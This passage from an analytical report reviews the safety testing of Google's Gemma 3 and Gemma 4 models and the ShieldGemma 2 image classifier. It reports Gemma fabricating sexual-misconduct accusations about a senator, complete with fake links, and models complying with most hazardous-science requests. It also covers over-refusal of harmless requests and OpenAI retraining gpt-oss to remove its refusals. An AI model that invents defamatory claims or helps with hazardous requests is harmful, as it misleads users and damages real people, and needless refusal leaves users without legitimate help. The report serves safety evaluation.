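"Ready-made" is a fair description for developers who want to block these three kinds of image and accept Google's definitions. Other developers still have to do most of the work of building a filter, because they must write a policy, collect test images and choose a threshold.

### Tests by others

Other teams published accuracy tests in 2026, mostly with labels that don't follow Google's policies. Their results vary wildly.

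Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, compared ShieldGemma 2 with its own classifier in *SingGuard* (2026). ShieldGemma 2 had an average F1 of 70.8 over six sets of images. It beat Meta's Llama Guard 4 (66.0) but lost to LlavaGuard (78.1), which had trailed it on every F1 score in Google's report. Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model of about the same size, scored 69.6. Ant Group's own models came first, as usually happens when a developer runs the test. The image sets also include hateful memes and crime scenes, which Google's policies don't clearly cover. Even so, the result suggests that ShieldGemma 2's lead in Google's report depended heavily on Google's definitions.

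Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026), in *KidsNanny*, compared ShieldGemma 2 with a child-safety filter that their company developed. They used UnsafeBench's original labels for sexual content, which mark 683 of 1,054 images as unsafe. ShieldGemma 2 caught 93.6% of the unsafe images, but its precision of 65.0% implies that it also flagged about 93% of the safe ones. Flagging every image would have given the same accuracy and a slightly higher F1.

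The team's figures are inconsistent, though this result would count heavily against ShieldGemma 2 if it were right. The team reports a recall of only 40% on 155 unsafe images that contain text, which means 93 misses, but it reports only 44 misses on the full set, which includes those images. The two tests may have used different settings. The team also found that ShieldGemma 2 passed about 99% of the images in a collection without any people, so it doesn't flag everything.

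*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, reports nearly the opposite result. The researchers recruited students in Ghana, Nigeria and India to find prompts that made image generators produce something harmful. The students submitted about 26,000 images, and ShieldGemma 2, at a threshold of 0.5, classified 55.5% of them as safe. It flagged 51% of the images the students had marked as violent, but only 15% of those they had marked as sexually explicit.

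Different definitions probably explain part of this. One picture reported for "sexual intimacy" showed two people sharing an umbrella, which is well outside Google's definition of explicit content. Different definitions don't explain why ShieldGemma 2 flagged 50% of the images marked as stereotypes, almost the same share as for violence, when it has no policy on stereotypes. Rastogi and colleagues also found little agreement between the kinds of harm the students and the classifier identified.

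Only one of these tests came from a team with no members from Google or a rival developer. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, had people rate 1,500 AI-generated images and compared the ratings with results from ShieldGemma and moderation tools from OpenAI and Amazon. The images the tools flagged were usually harmful (high precision), but the tools missed many harmful images (low recall), especially those containing stereotypes and hate speech. The researchers counted even mildly harmful images as unsafe, which makes low recall more likely.

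ShieldGemma 2 looks far too strict in one test and far too lenient in others. Some of this difference comes from the images and labels, and some may come from the policy wording and threshold each team used. A developer would learn more from testing it on a few hundred of their own images than from any of these scores.

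## Outside reactions, later findings and Gemma 4

### Launch coverage

Journalists covered Gemma 3 mostly as a small, fast rival to the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Fortune's *Google announces its answer to DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) and The Decoder's *Google releases new Gemma 3 open model family* both focused on the models' size and Google's claims that they beat larger competitors. Willison (2025), in *Notes on Google's Gemma 3*, called the licence "not-open-source". He downloaded a 17-gigabyte copy of the largest model with one command and had it write a web page and describe a photograph of pelicans, but didn't discuss safety.

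Press coverage of Gemma 3's safety mostly repeated the launch post. Meyer pointed out that open models are inherently risky because the company that releases them no longer controls them. He then repeated Google's account that it had tested Gemma 3 thoroughly, with "great emphasis" on harmful substances, but did not mention that Google had published no scores. The Decoder went beyond the post by covering the technical report's finding on memorised text.

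AI News (2025), a trade site, wrote that Gemma 3 had undergone evaluations "to mitigate risks of misuse". But a test reduces risk only if a bad result leads the company to change the model or withhold it, and Google never said what result would have done so. Farabet and Warkentin had also written that Google's approach "balances innovation with safety – tailoring testing intensity to model capabilities". AI News ended the quotation at "safety", omitting the post's clearest hint that Google had tested Gemma 3 less than it might have.

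Safety researchers seem to have said almost nothing in public about the lighter testing. Google disclosed it only in the technical report, where it was easy to miss, and it may not have seemed urgent because stronger open models were already available.

### Independent tests of Gemma 3

In the independent test that bears most directly on Google's claims, Gemma 3 27B gave harmful answers to about 80% of requests for help with hazardous science. DeepSeek-R1 did so for 84.9%, and GPT-4.1, a closed model from OpenAI, for 50.3%. The test, *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), gave 26 models 3,000 requests, 500 each in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The requests involve dangerous substances and concepts taken from official regulations, often with technical names in place of common ones, so recognizing the danger takes some expertise.

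This is hard to reconcile with the "minimal policy violations" in Google's model card, but the benchmark makes every model look worse than it would on ordinary requests. Jiang and colleagues first tried the requests on three small models and kept only those that drew a harmful answer from at least one. One of the three was Gemma 2 9B, so the remaining requests may be ones that Gemma models are especially prone to answer. Google's own prompts may also have been easier, or its policies narrower. Google published neither the prompts nor the violation rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap these differences explain.

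The *SoSBench* result counts much more against Google's claim about policy violations than against its claim of low risk, because an answer can break a policy and still be too inaccurate to help a poisoner. The result even slightly supports the low-risk claim, because it weakens the concern that Gemma 3 might have scored badly on Google's knowledge test by refusing to answer. A model that complies with four out of five openly harmful requests probably doesn't refuse many quiz questions, so its low scores more likely reflect a lack of knowledge.

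There is less evidence on bias. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) includes results for the smallest Gemma 3 model on StereoSet, a benchmark that measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype. An unbiased model would score 50%. On the part of the benchmark that tests choices within a single sentence, Gemma 3 1B scored 64.4% and Gemma 2 2B scored 66.6%. Gemma 3 did better on gender (69.9% against 75.1%) but worse on religion (68.8% against 62.8%). These differences are small, and the models differ in size. The test also used the pre-trained version of Gemma 3, which has had no safety training, so the results are weak evidence about the 27B model that most chatbot developers would choose.

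Open weights also let outsiders examine a model's internal activity, which they can't do with a closed model. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) tested the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B on credit risk decisions and examined its internal activity for bias that might not show in its answers. The researchers chose Gemma 3 partly because Google had also released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for interpreting that activity.

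Nobody seems to have filled the gap Google left on languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a test of safeguards in ten languages, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaking, with human annotators checking an AI judge. It came out ten months after Gemma 3, but the Gemma model it covers is Gemma 2. Nobody outside Google seems to have published a test of Gemma 3's knowledge of biological or chemical weapons either, the subject of Google's main safety claim.

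### The withdrawal from AI Studio

The best-known complaint about Gemma concerned false claims about real people, not weapons. At a US Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 29 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, told Markham Erickson, Google's vice president for government affairs, that Gemma had generated a false story about her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. In the story, Starbuck had been accused of child rape and Blackburn had publicly defended him. Erickson replied that hallucination, the tendency of language models to generate false information, was a known issue that Google was working to reduce. He added that he wasn't familiar with the examples, according to a transcript released by Blackburn's office.

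In a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, dated the next day, Blackburn (2025) gave a second example. When someone asked whether she had been accused of rape, Gemma made up an allegation of sexual misconduct during a 1987 campaign for the state senate and supplied links to supposed news articles. Nobody had made such an accusation, the campaign was in 1998, and the links led to error pages or unrelated stories. She asked Google to explain by 6 November how this had happened and which tests and filters should have prevented it.

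Blackburn published the letter on Friday 31 October, and within hours Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. Google didn't mention her. It wrote that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions, and said, "We never intended this to be a consumer tool or model." Blackburn didn't name a version of Gemma in her letter. VentureBeat identified the model as Gemma 3, which is plausible because Gemma 3 was then the main model in the family.

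Removing Gemma from AI Studio did not affect copies that people had already downloaded, because AI Studio ran Gemma on Google's own computers. Google also kept Gemma available to developers through its API, which it could have closed too.

Blackburn made this point herself three weeks later in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), a press release about her second letter, saying that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. By her account, Google had replied in writing that hallucinations were unavoidable in language models and that removing Gemma from AI Studio was enough to reduce the risk. She disagreed with both claims, noting that Gemini did not invent allegations when asked the same question.

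Her comparison with Gemini shows that Google could build a product that handled this question properly, but not that a much smaller model could do as well without any of Google's surrounding software. Her charge of bias against conservatives is weaker still, because two examples can't establish it. A proper test would ask the model the same questions about politicians of both parties. Google can't meet her demand to shut Gemma down "until you can control it", because people have already downloaded the model.

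Google's defence was that Gemma isn't meant for factual questions, which is consistent with the largest Gemma 3 model scoring only 10% on SimpleQA, a factual recall test. But the six content policies Google tested against don't clearly cover false accusations against real people, so a model could make them and still pass. Google also can't control who uses an open-weight model or what they ask it.

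### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Google tested the version of Gemma 3 that it released, but researchers have repeatedly shown that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, cites Google's first Gemma report as an example of safety testing that covers only the released version. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the team retrained the model to see how dangerous it could become.

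They imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, and trained further versions to be as capable as possible in hacking and, with access to a web browser, in biology.

On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. Someone who saw only that score could have mistaken the refusal for ignorance. After retraining, the model beat the expert baseline of about 20%, but it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The version trained for hacking barely improved and failed every simulated network attack unless it got hints.

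OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even the retrained model did not reach its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology as a similar OpenAI model trained without that cut. This should worry anyone who relies on data filtering, as Google partly does. Stricter filtering might work better, but developers can't assume it has removed a dangerous ability unless they test for that ability.

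Wallace and colleagues had fairly little specialised training data and used simple software tools, so a determined attacker might do better. They also didn't retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They acknowledged that small increases in risk can add up over a series of releases, which is the weakness in Google's argument from existing models.

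METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI said it had adopted. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI hadn't published clear criteria for "High". OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance but would not share them, so outsiders had to trust its judgement of what counted as "High", just as they had to trust Google's judgement of what counted as "low". OpenAI relied mainly on comparing gpt-oss with its closed model o3. That comparison was less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 was officially below "High" but already beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests.

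METR's review wasn't fully independent either. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve the text, and only recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days were in scope. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

Gemma 3 was weaker than gpt-oss, so a study on this scale would probably have been excessive. Google could have run a much smaller test by removing the refusals from one copy of Gemma 3, giving that copy the same quiz and publishing both scores. METR asked OpenAI for nearly the same thing, a breakdown of which failures came from refusal and which from lack of ability.

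### What Google published about Gemma 4

Gemma 4 came out in 2026, with a model card dated 2 April. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes five models with up to 31 billion parameters. They can work through a problem in writing before they answer, which made them far better at science and programming. On GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, the largest model scored 84.3%, compared with 42.4% for Gemma 3 and 64.7% for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Even the smallest Gemma 4 model, which is meant for phones, matches Gemma 3 27B on these questions. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the largest model scored 80.0%, up from 29.1% for Gemma 3.

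Gemma 3 gained eight points on GPQA Diamond, and Google tested whether it could help with harmful substances. Gemma 4 gained 42 points, but its report doesn't mention such a test. Google DeepMind wrote that Gemma 4 "undergoes the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models", which would be much more rigorous than the "streamlined" tests of Gemma 3. But it also repeated its earlier statement about balancing development speed with targeted testing, and it published no results that would show which description is more accurate.

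The report gives no violation rate, CBRN result or measurement of memorised text. The memorisation measurement had been the best-supported safety result for Gemma 3. Google DeepMind wrote that the models "produced minimal policy violations", repeating the Gemma 3 card, and that they were much safer than Gemma 3 while rarely refusing harmless requests. The report's list of content policies is shorter and no longer includes leaks of personal information or medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus.

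Other developers publish comparable biology results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of Beam and 12 open models from other developers on the same four sets of biology questions that OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Gemma 4 isn't among the models tested, but Google could run the same tests and publish directly comparable scores.

Outside researchers have measured how often Gemma 4 gives harmful answers. For *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag took 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 500 from WildGuard, and created versions in up to 60 languages. They also wrote harmless requests with similar wording to test whether models refuse too much. An AI judge rated the answers. The table shows percentages, and lower is better in every column.

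| Model | HarmBench: harmful answers, English | HarmBench: harmful answers, translated | WildGuard: harmful answers, English | WildGuard: harmful answers, translated | Harmless requests refused (HarmBench / WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 / 7.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 / 17.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 31.8 / 45.1 |
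| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 7.7 / 12.8 |

Most of Gemma 4's rates can fairly be called "minimal", though Qwen3.5, a Chinese model of similar size, did better on all four measures of harm. Translating the requests made Gemma 4 four times as likely to give a harmful answer on WildGuard but slightly less likely on HarmBench. The ratio is rough because the English figures come from so few harmful answers (0.8% of 500 requests is four). Still, a developer who had tested only in English on WildGuard would have underestimated the harmful answers in other languages, and Google's English-only tests of Gemma 3 had this weakness. The averages could also hide particular languages in which the model does much worse.

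Neuwinger and colleagues used Gemma 4 itself to write and translate the requests, which may have affected the model's results. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of the apparent overcaution was probably reasonable.

A user of the smaller Gemma 4 models complained on Google's developer forum that Google had overdone the safety training. In the post, *Gemma 4 IT EXCESSIVE safety brainwashing*, the user wrote that the models' written reasoning deals with safety even for basic requests, and that Gemini is less restrictive. The user accepted refusals about bombs and viruses but wanted a model that runs on a person's own computer to be freer than a hosted one. The post had one like. The low refusal rates in the table don't support the complaint, but they come from the 31B model and don't measure how much of the models' reasoning deals with safety.

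Google also changed the licence to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that contains no list of banned uses. The Gemma 4 report doesn't mention the prohibited-use policy that came with earlier models. Running a phishing scheme with Gemma 4 may break the law, but it doesn't break the licence as it would with Gemma 3. The practical loss for safety is probably small because the old terms were hard to enforce, though Google gives up a contractual reason to ask a hosting service to cut off a customer.

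Google has since added DiffusionGemma (June 2026) and EmbeddingGemma 2 (October) to the Gemma family, according to Google DeepMind's index of model cards. ShieldGemma 2 is still the newest image-safety classifier listed there, so developers who want Google's own filter for the images they send to Gemma 4 have to use one built on Gemma 3.
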